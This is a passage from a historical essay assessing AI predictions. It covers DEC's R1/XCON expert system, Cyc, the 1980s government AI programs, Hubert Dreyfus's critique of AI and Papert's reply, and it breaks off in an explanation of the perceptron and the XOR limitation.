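Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had a problem that was better suited to the method. The company let customers choose from hundreds of components for a VAX computer, so most orders were one of a kind. Some lacked an essential part or combined parts that would not work together. DEC had tried and failed several times to check orders with conventional software. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on R1, which DEC later called XCON. The program completed each order and drew diagrams showing where each of about 90 components should go.

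R1 reasoned forward from the order. It found the rules whose conditions matched the configuration so far, applied one, and repeated the process. For example, if the program had chosen a type of module but not yet placed it, and a suitable slot was free, one rule told it to check for panel space. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, estimates that a typical order took 1,000 steps with an average of three possible paths at each. That makes 3<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>477</sup>, possible sequences, far more than any computer could search. R1's rules contained enough knowledge to pick a good next step, so it almost never had to go back and needed very little search. This is probably the best evidence for Feigenbaum's view that knowledge could replace search.

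The amount of knowledge the program needed surprised even McDermott. His prototype had about 250 rules, which he guessed was half of what it needed, but five months later it had 750. Special situations had required twice as many rules as the basic task. DEC then had six experts check the program's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and 10 of these concerned details that the human configurers did not work out.

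After this test, people at DEC expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right before long. Instead, from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes, including data-entry errors and complaints where nothing was wrong. If each report concerned a different order, the other three classes leave about 24% of orders with a real fault in R1's rules or parts database. R1 had made 12 mistakes in 50 orders during the test, so it was doing roughly as well as before, and the expectation of 90% had no basis.

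R1 did improve. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy, and was saving DEC $25 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the same saving, while a University of Auckland page gives about $40 million and attributes the figure to DEC. It is hard to know which figure is more accurate. DEC sold computers and software for AI, so it had a reason to advertise a large number, and it is unclear whether any of these figures subtracts the cost of upkeep.

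*R1 And Beyond*, by the DEC employee Polit, says maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC planned a group of twelve to maintain the program, and the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. DEC eventually gave new maintainers a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1987 the program had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. The program still performed well, but it had become so difficult to change that DEC developed a new programming language for its successor.

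### Why the boom ended

Feigenbaum and most companies claimed that programs could perform like specialists in narrow fields, and MYCIN and R1 support that claim. They were not claiming human-level AI. The Computer Museum's *Expert Systems Wall* (1985) reports that by the mid-1980s industry was using several hundred expert systems, for tasks from canning soup to planning space missions. Companies were investing around $1 billion a year.

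The business claims were much less accurate than the technical ones. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, reports that a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller. The best-known vendors sold "shells", expert systems without the rules, which customers were supposed to add themselves. But most of the cost of an expert system lay in collecting the rules, so a shell saved customers little. Makers of specialized computers for running Lisp lost their market when general-purpose workstations became cheaper and better. Because their collapse reflected changes in the computer industry, it is very little evidence about whether rules can produce intelligence.

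Collecting the rules was slow because experts could not just recite what they knew. McDermott's experts remembered a fact when they saw R1 make a mistake that the fact would have prevented. They swore that they had told him everything about two parts of the task, so he wrote those parts as ordinary fixed procedures. The experts were wrong, and he had to replace the procedures with rules. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had a more radical explanation, that real experts do not follow rules at all.

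The systems were also brittle, meaning they became unreliable at the edge of their knowledge, often without warning. In the invented example above, a fever and a stiff neck always point to meningitis. A doctor who hears that the patient has flu and was in a car crash yesterday will think of another explanation, but the program will still point to meningitis unless somebody has written a rule about car crashes. A builder can add that rule, but countless other ordinary facts might matter, and most have nothing to do with medicine.

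Senator lists brittleness first among the limitations that led people to see expert systems as a failed technology, but the evidence on individual systems is more complicated. Gill traced what became of early expert systems and found that companies had stopped using most of them between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Most of the abandoned systems had not missed their technical or economic goals. They fell out of use because users had not accepted them, developers had left, priorities had changed, or nobody had managed the move from development to maintenance.

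These findings are compatible. Gill studied systems that had been built, so his sample leaves out tasks that were too open-ended for anyone to attempt. And a program that only its developers can keep up to date has a technical weakness, even if it shows up as a staffing problem. Still, Gill's results count against the simple story that companies tried expert systems and found they didn't work.

### Cyc and the general claim

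Douglas Lenat, another AI researcher from Stanford, believed that common sense would cure brittleness and that people would have to type it in. In 1984 he started Cyc at a research consortium that American computer companies ran in Texas. His team used a formal language to write down facts too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia, such as that dead people stay dead and that nobody can be in two places at once.

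Lenat and Feigenbaum set out the theory behind the project in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, first published in 1987. Their knowledge principle is that a program must know a great deal about its world to perform a complex task well. By itself, this would justify only more expert systems. They added the breadth hypothesis that a program must be able to fall back on more general knowledge, or draw analogies with distant subjects, to cope with the unexpected.

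Together these ideas formed a plan for reaching general intelligence. People would enter knowledge by hand for about ten years. By the mid-1990s, the program would have enough knowledge to learn mainly by reading, with people helping when it got stuck, and eventually it would make its own discoveries. Feigenbaum therefore endorsed the general claim as well as the narrow one, but few of the companies that bought or sold expert systems were counting on the general one.

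In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. The project eventually took well over a thousand person-years, and Cyc came to hold tens of millions of rules and facts. Cycorp, the company that inherited the project, found some paying customers, including hospitals and government agencies. But Cyc never reached the point where it could add most of its knowledge by reading, instead of having people enter it by hand. Lenat was still leading the project when he died in 2023, almost three decades after Cyc was due to reach that point.

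Cyc missed a milestone the project had set in advance, despite having several times the labor its founder had asked for and about forty years of steadily faster computers. That makes it hard to argue that Cyc only needed more time or money, so it is better evidence about its method than most abandoned projects are. It doesn't prove that hand-written knowledge could never be enough, and Cycorp published too little for outsiders to judge exactly how far the project got.

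The breadth hypothesis has held up better than the plan built on it. Large language models also depend on very broad knowledge, and Senator describes them as another method of capturing it. They get it from internet text, which is extensive but unchecked, and store it in a form that people can hardly inspect. Lenat and Feigenbaum were probably right that a general system needs enormous amounts of everyday knowledge, but they were wrong to think that people had to write out much of it in logic before a machine could learn from reading.

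### The government programs and the 1984 warnings

Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent about $400 million on it over ten years. The ministry wanted parallel computers that could draw logical inferences quickly, and programs that would use them to converse, translate and reason from large amounts of stored knowledge. The engineers built working parallel machines, but the programs fell far short of those aims. Ordinary computers had meanwhile become much faster, and industry had little use for the specialized ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

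The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started its Strategic Computing program in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. DARPA planned three demonstrations: a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle management system for naval commanders. In tests, the vehicle followed roads slowly but had trouble with shadows and changing light, and DARPA dropped it in the late 1980s. The program produced some useful technology but came nowhere near the broad machine intelligence its planners had described. It did not test expert systems alone, because it also depended on new hardware, and the vehicle relied mostly on computer vision.

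Some AI researchers had seen trouble coming. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces a panel from the field's main American conference in 1984. The panel's chair, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built R1), described a worst case for the next five years: Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail to roll, the Fifth Generation goes nowhere, every startup fails, and researchers rename their projects because nobody will fund AI. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter".

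McDermott's scenario was a fairly good description of what followed. DARPA cut its AI funding sharply from about 1987, investors left, and researchers did start to avoid the term "AI" in proposals. The scenario put the end of the Fifth Generation about three years too early, and several of the startups survived into the late 1990s. But McDermott had also told the audience that neither the scenario nor a milder version of it was very likely, and a milder version happened, which counts against citing him as a prophet. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was further off, because he thought government funding was likely to continue.

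Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more pessimistic. He said that large companies were setting up AI groups, and that many of the people in them had only read a book on the subject. When the groups disappointed, he expected company presidents to complain to senior people at the Defense Department, and support for the whole field to suffer. Polit describes several groups inside DEC competing for the few trained researchers available, which fits part of this account. Schank allowed that AI might deliver what companies wanted, but years later than they expected. He also recalled that a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. He had replied that he could do it all in ten years, but he had not done so.

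Schank's main complaint was that the field had stopped doing science. He recalled a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies and thought it was terrific that a computer could now hold everything a person knows. When Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied that expert systems did exactly that.

The developer had mistaken the narrow claim for the general one, and anyone who counts the whole boom as a failed attempt at human-level AI makes much the same mistake. Most of the money went into programs for tasks like configuring computers, and it disappeared largely because of prices, staffing and inflated sales forecasts. Cyc belongs in a record of failed claims that a method was enough for human-level AI, but R1 does not, because nobody expected it to become generally intelligent and it did the job DEC wanted.

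The methods remained in use. Oracle and other companies built rule processing into their database systems, and NASA developed a rule language called CLIPS that drew on one of the commercial shells. Manufacturers now routinely use configuration software, which few people ordering a car or a kitchen would think of as AI. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, traces this software back to R1 through later systems that described products with models as well as rules.

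## What did Dreyfus predict, and how much of it came true?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that much of human skill does not consist of rules, well before companies discovered how hard it was to get rules out of specialists. He taught at MIT and spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, where he gave the talk on which he based his 1965 paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*.

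Dreyfus asked the fairly modest question of how far a digital computer could show "the sort of simple intelligent behavior characteristic of children". He left aside whether machines could fall in love or be conscious. His record is easier to judge than that of most philosophical critics of AI because his forecasts concern what machines can do.

### Early success, then unexpected difficulty

Dreyfus divided AI into game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the first three, he found a striking early success, then confident forecasts, then unexpected difficulties. Pattern recognition lacked even the early success. He measured the disappointments against the researchers' own forecasts. In about 1959, for example, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, already a skeptic about machine translation, reported an estimate that a reliable machine for reading print was five years away. In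 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard expected such machines to handle only very uniform material, such as typewritten pages, for the foreseeable future.

Dreyfus thought early successes misled people because researchers counted any step toward human intelligence as progress. By that standard, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon. Dreyfus later used this comparison to illustrate what he called the first-step fallacy. The alchemists in his title made the same mistake. They had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, so they spent centuries trying to make gold.

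This pattern alone doesn't prove that there is a limit, because a struggling field may just need another decade or a bigger machine. Dreyfus saw this and asked whether progress was only getting harder or had reached a real discontinuity. To show that it had, he described three things that people do and programs did not.

### Three human abilities

He called one of them fringe consciousness. Newell and Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud, and the player began by noticing that an enemy rook was undefended, before working through possible moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". A player considers fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so he can't have found that rook by consciously checking every piece and every possible defender. Dreyfus asked why, if the player had instead done this counting unconsciously, and so quickly and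 well, he would finish the job slowly and consciously. He concluded that cues from the whole board influence what a player notices, without the player considering them one by one.

This is a good argument against unconscious counting, but it doesn't rule out every mechanical explanation. Simon came to believe that masters recognize thousands of familiar patterns, and a program can store patterns too.

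Another ability was telling the essential from the accidental. While solving a logic problem, a student and the General Problem Solver both picked the same rule. The program applied it to the current expression, but the student saw that this would undo an earlier step, so he went back and corrected that step instead. Newell and Simon admitted that nothing in their program corresponded to this. With Shaw, they had also described a planning method that first ignores a problem's unimportant details. It depended on the programmers, who had divided the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program started. This is probably Dreyfus's most telling example, because people had done the part of the work that seemed to need insight.

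The remaining ability was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and "stay within a mile" when one scientist says it to another at a bomb test. People make the meaning only as precise as their purpose requires. Dreyfus thought recognizing complicated patterns took all three abilities together. For example, someone who knows Cézanne's work can recognize an unfamiliar painting as his without being able to list features that all his paintings share.

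### Regress and circularity

Dreyfus then argued that better programming would not supply these abilities. He said that a digital computer can only handle separate, definite pieces of information, which causes problems in everyday situations.

Suppose a computer is betting on a horse race. It can look up each horse's age, jockey and past results. But a horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or a jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and occasionally such a fact decides the race. The computer would never finish if it checked every fact that might matter, but if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss one that decides the race.

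Adding a planning program to pick out the relevant facts doesn't solve the problem, because the program needs some way to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. It would need a planner of its own, which would need another, and so on. Only a person who steps in and makes the distinction can stop the regress.

The meaning of a word depends on its context, but the context consists of other words, whose meanings depend on their own contexts. A machine that must fix each meaning exactly before using it has nowhere to start. Dreyfus found the same circularity in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on threats elsewhere on the board, and assessing those threats involves working out which pieces are in danger.

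Dreyfus conceded that the brain is a physical system, so in principle a digital computer could solve the equations that describe it and produce the same behavior. But nobody knew the equations, and solving even the simplest of them would take far too long. His claim of impossibility was therefore about what anyone could do in practice.

### The four areas

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas, according to whether they needed the three human abilities. In substance his classification was as follows.

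| Area | What the activities are like | Examples | Suitable programs | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context don't matter; people learn by repetition | Memory games, mazes by trial and error, word-by-word translation, responses to rigid patterns | Decision trees, searching a list | Good |
| Non-formal | Meaning and context matter but nobody has spelled them out; people learn from examples | Riddles, loosely defined problems, translation of natural language, varied and distorted patterns | None | "Totally intractable" |
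| Simple formal | Every meaning is explicit; people learn by rule | Nim, checkers, theorems that a mechanical procedure can settle, reading typed pages | Exact procedures, limited search | Good |
| Complex formal | The rules are explicit, but there are too many possibilities to work through; people learn by rule and practice | Chess, go, complicated planning, theorems in fields where no mechanical procedure settles everything, complex patterns in noise | Search guided by rules of thumb | Small |

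Dreyfus used the table to explain why AI had succeeded in some areas. Researchers had assumed that intelligence was a continuum, and therefore that a program that proved easy theorems was on its way to understanding English. Dreyfus thought they had done well in two areas and were now attempting two others that required something different. He wrote that significant progress there "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing example was the human brain.

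Dreyfus became more confident as the paper went on. In the middle he wrote that only experiments could determine how far better machines and programs would push the frontier, and that the boundary "may be near". Twenty pages later he wrote that it "is near" and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". Nothing in between justifies the change. His arguments about regress and circularity, if they work, show that a boundary exists but not that it is close.

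### Papert's reply

The most detailed early answer came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT with Marvin Minsky. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, was openly contemptuous of Dreyfus, and the tone has distracted from some good arguments. He began by separating three claims that Dreyfus tended to run together:

1. There is a limit, somewhere, to what digital computers can do.
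2. AI research has stagnated.
3. The limit is not far beyond what programs have already done.

Papert agreed that computers have limits. They can't draw a round square, for example, but neither can people, and he thought that knowing a limit exists doesn't help a researcher unless somebody says where it is. He complained that Dreyfus had claimed the field was stagnating without offering any measure of progress, and had mostly read early papers from an anthology published in 1963. He also thought that outsiders were likely to mistake a maturing field for a stagnant one. The first aviation researchers built and flew whole airplanes, while many of their successors studied metals and could not have built an airplane. In Papert's view, Dreyfus's claim that the limit was near rested on the supposed stagnation and a series of bad arguments.

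The error he found most often was what he called the "unthinkable fallacy": taking your own inability to think of a procedure as a reason to believe that there isn't one. His example was the circle of word and context. By the same reasoning, he said, nobody could solve these equations:

x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Each equation gives x only in terms of y, and y only in terms of x, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x = 100 and y = 1. A method can find two unknowns that depend on each other if it treats them together. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. They can define the factorial of a number n as n times the factorial of n − 1, as long as they add that the factorial of 0 is 1. The calculation then stops at 0, and the factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6.

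Papert concluded more generally from the equations that a machine that handles only definite symbols can still leave open what they stand for. To a computer, x is a definite symbol, but its value can stay open until the program works it out. This contradicts an assumption central to Dreyfus's case, that definite data must have definite meanings.

Papert accused Dreyfus of committing another fallacy in the betting example by holding the machine to a superhuman standard. A computer that ignores some facts will sometimes miss a decisive one, but so will every human who bets on horses.

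He also complained that Dreyfus ignored computing capacity. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. Papert joked that his theory of computation recognized no number between "twenty" and "enormous". The joke had a specific target. To explain why checkers was easier than chess, Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore every possibility as far as twenty moves ahead. If each position offers only five moves, that makes

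5<sup>20</sup> ≈ 95 trillion

lines of play. A computer that examined one every microsecond would need about three years to choose a single move. The line Dreyfus drew between checkers and chess was therefore much less clear than his table suggested.

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which won easily. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game above Dreyfus's statement that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Dreyfus objected that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. The wording supports him, but Papert offered him an awkward choice. If MacHack was a significant development, Dreyfus had been wrong to say that such developments must wait for a new kind of computer. If it was not, because it couldn't beat the world champion, then he was only denying that machines would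 soon outdo the best humans, which would not make ordinary optimism about AI self-delusion.

Papert's arguments about logic are mostly stronger than Dreyfus's, but his evidence of progress has held up less well. He cited Daniel Bobrow's program for solving algebra problems in English, Thomas Evans's program for geometric analogies, and Adolfo Guzman's program for picking out objects in line drawings. All three worked in small, closed worlds, and nobody managed to extend them to ordinary life, which fits Dreyfus's pattern fairly well. Papert also dismissed as romantics the people who expected intelligence to emerge from machines that were randomly connected, self-organizing or "merely unintelligible". That description is reasonably accurate for deep learning, in which a network starts with random connection strengths, adjusts them by itself, and ends up in a state its developers can only partly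 interpret.

### The scorecard

Dreyfus gave no dates for most of his claims, so a fair test is whether digital computers have done the things he called intractable or nearly intractable, and how they did them.

| Activity | Dreyfus in 1965 | What digital computers have done | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating ordinary text | Intractable | Often usable by the 2000s; fluent between major languages from about 2016 | Statistics from translated texts, then neural networks |
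| Recognizing varied and distorted patterns | Intractable | Read handwriting on bank checks in the 1990s; identified everyday objects in photographs from 2012 | Neural networks that learn from labeled examples |
| Riddles | Intractable | Beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011; answered ordinary riddles in the 2020s | Text search with learned scoring, then large language models |
| Loosely defined problems | Intractable | Handled many everyday requests from about 2022 | Large language models |
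| Chess | Small prospects | Beat the world champion in 1997 | Search, with evaluation rules that people mostly wrote |
| Go | Small prospects | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016 | Neural networks combined with search |
| Hard theorem proving | Small prospects | Proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 | Symbolic search; then a large language model working with a mathematician |

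Some of these successes are incomplete; translation, for instance, is still worse for languages with little written material. But "totally intractable" is a strong claim, and ordinary digital hardware can now perform all four activities to which Dreyfus applied it. Translation took about fifty years to become fluent, however, so anyone who had planned on it in 1965 would have done better to listen to Dreyfus than to the enthusiasts.

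His practical advice was also good. He recommended that people and computers work together, and thought that a chess player who left the work of calculating moves to a machine would be formidable. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, although several grandmasters had entered. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

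People argue most about what Dreyfus said about chess. *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) checks the stories about him against what he had written. He had mentioned only that a ten-year-old beat one particular program in 1960, which journalists later reported as a claim that no computer would beat a ten-year-old. The day after Deep Blue defeated Kasparov, Dreyfus said on American television that he had always considered chess a formal game which computers could in principle play at world-champion level. His 1965 paper supports this, since it says that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit. But it also lists chess among the "uncomputable games", meaning uncomputable in practice, and Dreyfus was wrong about that.

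Martin and Williams reconstruct how he got there. He could see only a few ways for a computer to play chess well. It could trace every line of play to the end, which would take far too long. It could use a shortcut, of the kind that exists for nim. In nim, players take turns removing matches from one row at a time, and whoever takes the last match wins. A computer can play perfectly without looking ahead, by writing the size of each row in binary and leaving an even number of 1s in every column. With rows of 3, 4 and 5 matches, the numbers are

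011, 100, 101.

The middle column contains a single 1, so the right move is to take two matches from the row of three. That leaves 001, 100 and 101, with an even number of 1s in each column. Nobody knows a method like this for chess. The last option was to search only the promising moves, using rules of thumb from strong players, but Dreyfus believed that strong players could not put what they knew into rules.

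According to Martin and Williams, Dreyfus overlooked that a machine could use expert skill without any expert having to explain it. Deep Blue stored 700,000 games by grandmasters and favored moves that had worked for strong players in the same position. These games probably didn't decide the match, because Deep Blue's main strength was the speed of its search. The skill doesn't have to come from people, either. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs. Dreyfus had left out learning from examples in general, whether people or machines produce them.

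### The diagnosis and the impossibility claim

Dreyfus made two claims that have held up very differently. He argued that explicit rules written by people cannot capture skill and context. He also argued that no digital computer can match people where skill and context matter.

Translation is a good test of both. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, follow two short sentences through seventy years of methods: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A rule-based system that processes one sentence at a time may well mistranslate "duck" as the bird. A system that pieces together old translations gets the meaning right if its collection includes a similar sentence. A statistical system uses the fact that "duck" more often means lowering one's head when it appears near "football". A large language model processes the whole passage and weighs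 the words against one another. The outputs they describe are invented illustrations, not test results, but the order of the methods matches the history. Translation became fluent only after researchers stopped trying to write down the rules.

Modern translation networks also show what was wrong with the argument about circularity. Such a network represents each word as a list of numbers, which at first reflects all the ways people use the word. It then calculates how strongly each word should affect each of the others, adjusts all the lists at the same time, and repeats this many times. "Football" and "hitting" shift the numbers for "duck" toward the movement and away from the bird, while "duck" in turn affects how the network represents "hitting". No word's meaning has to be settled before the others can be. Papert's simultaneous equations work on much the same principle, on a tiny scale.

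Every number in a neural network is definite, and the computer processes it with exact arithmetic. If regress and circularity ruled out success for all digital computers, they would rule it out for neural networks too. The success of these networks therefore refutes the impossibility claim. The error is the one Papert identified, inferring definite meanings from definite data.

Dreyfus should have been more cautious, because he had granted that a digital computer could simulate a process that did not work by rules. He considered only the method that required the most computation, solving the equations of brain chemistry. A much cruder imitation of nerve cells turned out to be enough for everything in his table. Frank Rosenblatt had already simulated an early neural network of this kind, the perceptron, on an IBM computer in the late 1950s, but Dreyfus did not discuss it.

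The diagnosis has held up much better. In all the activities Dreyfus called intractable, the methods that worked learned from examples, while projects that relied on hand-written knowledge, such as Cyc, fell short. Go supports his diagnosis. In his table, Dreyfus wrote that go requires "global intuition and detailed counting out". AlphaGo, DeepMind's winning program, did something quite close to zeroing in and then counting out. One network picked out a few promising moves, another estimated who was ahead, and a search then tested the moves.

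Chess is the main evidence against Dreyfus's diagnosis. Deep Blue searched enough positions to make up for its crude rules, so it did not need anything like a master's eye for the board. The success of neural networks shows only that people failed to find a working set of rules in several decades of trying, not that no set would ever have worked. It also does not establish how people do these things. Centrone and colleagues describe what language models do as a refined form of brute force, which Dreyfus would hardly have accepted as human insight.

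Dreyfus was therefore right that symbolic AI was not enough, and he said so when most AI researchers believed otherwise. But he wrongly attributed the limits of symbolic AI to computers in general.

### Dreyfus after 1965

Dreyfus turned to expert systems in *Mind over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research. They had developed its main idea in a 1980 report for the US Air Force. The brothers argued that people start by following rules and gradually stop as they improve. A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, whereas an experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and the feel of the road. The book describes five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. Since an expert system consists of rules, they expected it to become competent at best.

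They supported this with a small experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The result suggests that strong players do not need much conscious calculation, at least in fast chess, but a single player is weak evidence.

The Dreyfuses predicted a ceiling of competence that was too low for narrow tasks such as MYCIN's. Doctors still had to examine the patients, though, which takes much of the skill that interested the Dreyfuses. Their account also explains why McDermott's experts at DEC could correct R1's mistakes more easily than they could state what they knew.

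By 1988 neural networks were popular again. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus called symbolic AI a degenerating research program, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for a line of research that has stopped producing new successes. They blamed the problem of common sense. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years learns how they behave, but attempts to write this knowledge down either presupposed more common sense or became impossibly complicated. They suspected that no theory of this knowledge existed, because it was know-how.

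The Dreyfus brothers were more sympathetic to neural networks but hardly more confident in them. The new approach, they wrote, "may simply be getting a deserved chance to fail". Hubert had by then stopped saying that intelligence would require non-digital machines. The brothers accepted that researchers could simulate networks on digital computers, but now doubted whether the networks would generalize as people do.

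Their argument starts from a puzzle found in intelligence tests. The sequence 1, 2, 4 might continue with 8, if each number is double the last, or with 7, if the steps are 1, 2 and 3. Any set of examples fits many rules, and people mostly agree on which ones are reasonable, but a network has no sense of this. Its designer can restrict the rules it can learn, but then the common sense belongs to the designer, and the network will fail in situations the designer did not foresee. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that a network might need the size and structure of a human brain to generalize as we do. To learn from its own experience, it would also have to share our needs and emotions and have a body like ours.

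Large language models have resolved much of this problem. Nobody gave them human needs or bodies, and their designers did not specify in advance which generalizations were appropriate for a legal letter or a recipe. The models seem to have picked up much of the shared sense of what is reasonable from the enormous amount of text that people wrote. The Dreyfuses were right that the problem was real, since language models still sometimes draw lessons from their training that no person would, but they overestimated what it would take to make progress on it.

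In 1992 Dreyfus reissued his main book, *What Computers Can't Do*, as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. According to Schuering and Schmid's *What Can Computers Do Now?*, the reissue criticizes learning systems for predicting and imitating without understanding.

By 2007 Dreyfus was also criticizing AI researchers who agreed with him, including some who had tried to build machines based on the ideas of Martin Heidegger, the philosopher who had shaped much of his view of everyday skill. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian*, he praised Rodney Brooks of MIT for building robots that responded directly to their surroundings instead of consulting an internal model. But he objected that the robots reacted only to fixed features of the environment and could not learn that something had become important. He found more promise in the neuroscientist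 Walter Freeman's account of how brains work. Even so, he thought that a machine with our sense of what matters would need a detailed model of a human body, with its pleasures and pains, and of a human culture. That is a much more demanding standard than the childlike behavior he had asked about in 1965.

### How later writers have judged him

Armstrong and colleagues reviewed the 1965 paper in 2014 and were impressed. Dreyfus had correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, often for the right reasons, such as the ambiguity of language. Because he had no background in AI, they think a reader in 1965 could reasonably have doubted him. But they think experts should still have treated his analysis as a possibility and watched whether the cycle of success and difficulty continued. They consider his main fault to be pushing his predictions to extremes, and cite as counterexamples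 programs that had beaten everyone at chess, translated most passages understandably, and won at *Jeopardy!*.

They also see no reason to consider his later explanations of what he had meant. That is a little unfair about chess, since he already distinguished principle from practice in 1965, but it is sound for the paper as a whole, in which he plainly told researchers to expect little more from digital computers. The evidence against him is also much stronger now than in 2014, when a defender could still point to computers' weakness at Go and to clumsy machine translations.

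Some more recent writers defend Dreyfus by requiring more than performance from AI. Schuering and Schmid concluded in 2024 that systems combining neural networks with explicit rules had not completely proved him wrong. They say that a self-driving car that hits a pole to avoid a pedestrian, for example, is following its programming and not really reasoning about ethics. That may be true, but Dreyfus's 1965 forecasts were about behavior, so a system that does what he said machines could not do counts against them, whatever is going on inside it. Centrone and colleagues are more careful. They say that the quality of machine translation calls his criticism into question "at least from a purely behaviourist perspective", which leaves open whether the machine understands anything.

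Martin and Williams offer a more interesting defense of Dreyfus, suggesting that tools like ChatGPT get their skill from people. People acquired know-how by living and working in the world, and left traces of it in their writing. Because the machine relies on those traces and on people's prompts, Martin and Williams regard it as one component of a larger system that includes its human partners. On this view, Dreyfus could still be right that intelligence comes from embodied, practiced skill. They add that he would have had to revise his critique, because he had not foreseen that machines could draw on such skill without anyone turning it into rules.

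This is plausible for language models, though it concedes that a machine without a body can acquire the results of having one. It explains less about AlphaZero, which learned without human games. The limits that its defenders mention can also go out of date quickly. Martin and Williams reported that deductive logic did not seem to be ChatGPT's "strongest suit", but later language models have become much better at it.

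Dreyfus also made a prediction about physical skills, where the case for embodiment is easiest to test. In a 1967 article he considered whether a robot could play ping-pong. MIT's robot then took minutes to pick up a block, and a ping-pong robot would have to finish its calculations before the ball arrived, so he judged the outlook "not very promising". Papert replied that the speed of the arm was a routine engineering problem, and that he had started the talk of a ping-pong robot as a joke. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot played table tennis against 29 people and won 13 matches. It beat all the beginners and lost to all the advanced players.

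## Why were neural networks written off, and what does their return show?

Most of the programs that proved Dreyfus wrong about computers were neural networks, which AI researchers had largely given up on by 1970. Neural networks are the only method in this history that was rejected and later became dominant.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, demonstrated the perceptron to reporters in Washington with the Office of Naval Research, which funded the work. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

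The perceptron had not been built yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM 704. The simulation learned from 30 to 40 examples whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and was right in 97 out of 100 trials. Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the perceptron judged two pictures similar if they overlapped, so it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size in random positions.

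A perceptron has a "retina" of input points. Each association unit receives signals from some of these points through fixed connections and passes signals to an output unit through connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The output unit adds up the weighted signals and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. After a wrong answer, the training procedure adjusts the weights to favor the right answer. If any setting of the weights can do the task, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections.

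Rosenblatt told the *Times* that later perceptrons would recognize people and call out their names. He said that translating speech into another language would be only one more step, though a difficult one. Neural networks now do both. Since he gave no dates, his prediction holds for the broad family of methods, but no enlarged version of his 1958 machine would have been enough.

Rosenblatt was more careful than his reputation suggests. He compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and his 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems. One was how to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights. Another, which he found especially baffling, was how to separate a figure from its background.

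### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The simplest example of the limits they studied is "exclusive or", or XOR. The output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs feed straight into an output unit with weights a and b and threshold t. The unit then has to meet four conditions:

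- With both inputs off, it stays silent: 0 ≤ t.
- With only the first on, it fires: a > t.
- With only the second on, it fires: b > t.
- With both on, it stays silent: a + b ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives a + b > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no amount of training can find values that satisfy all the conditions.

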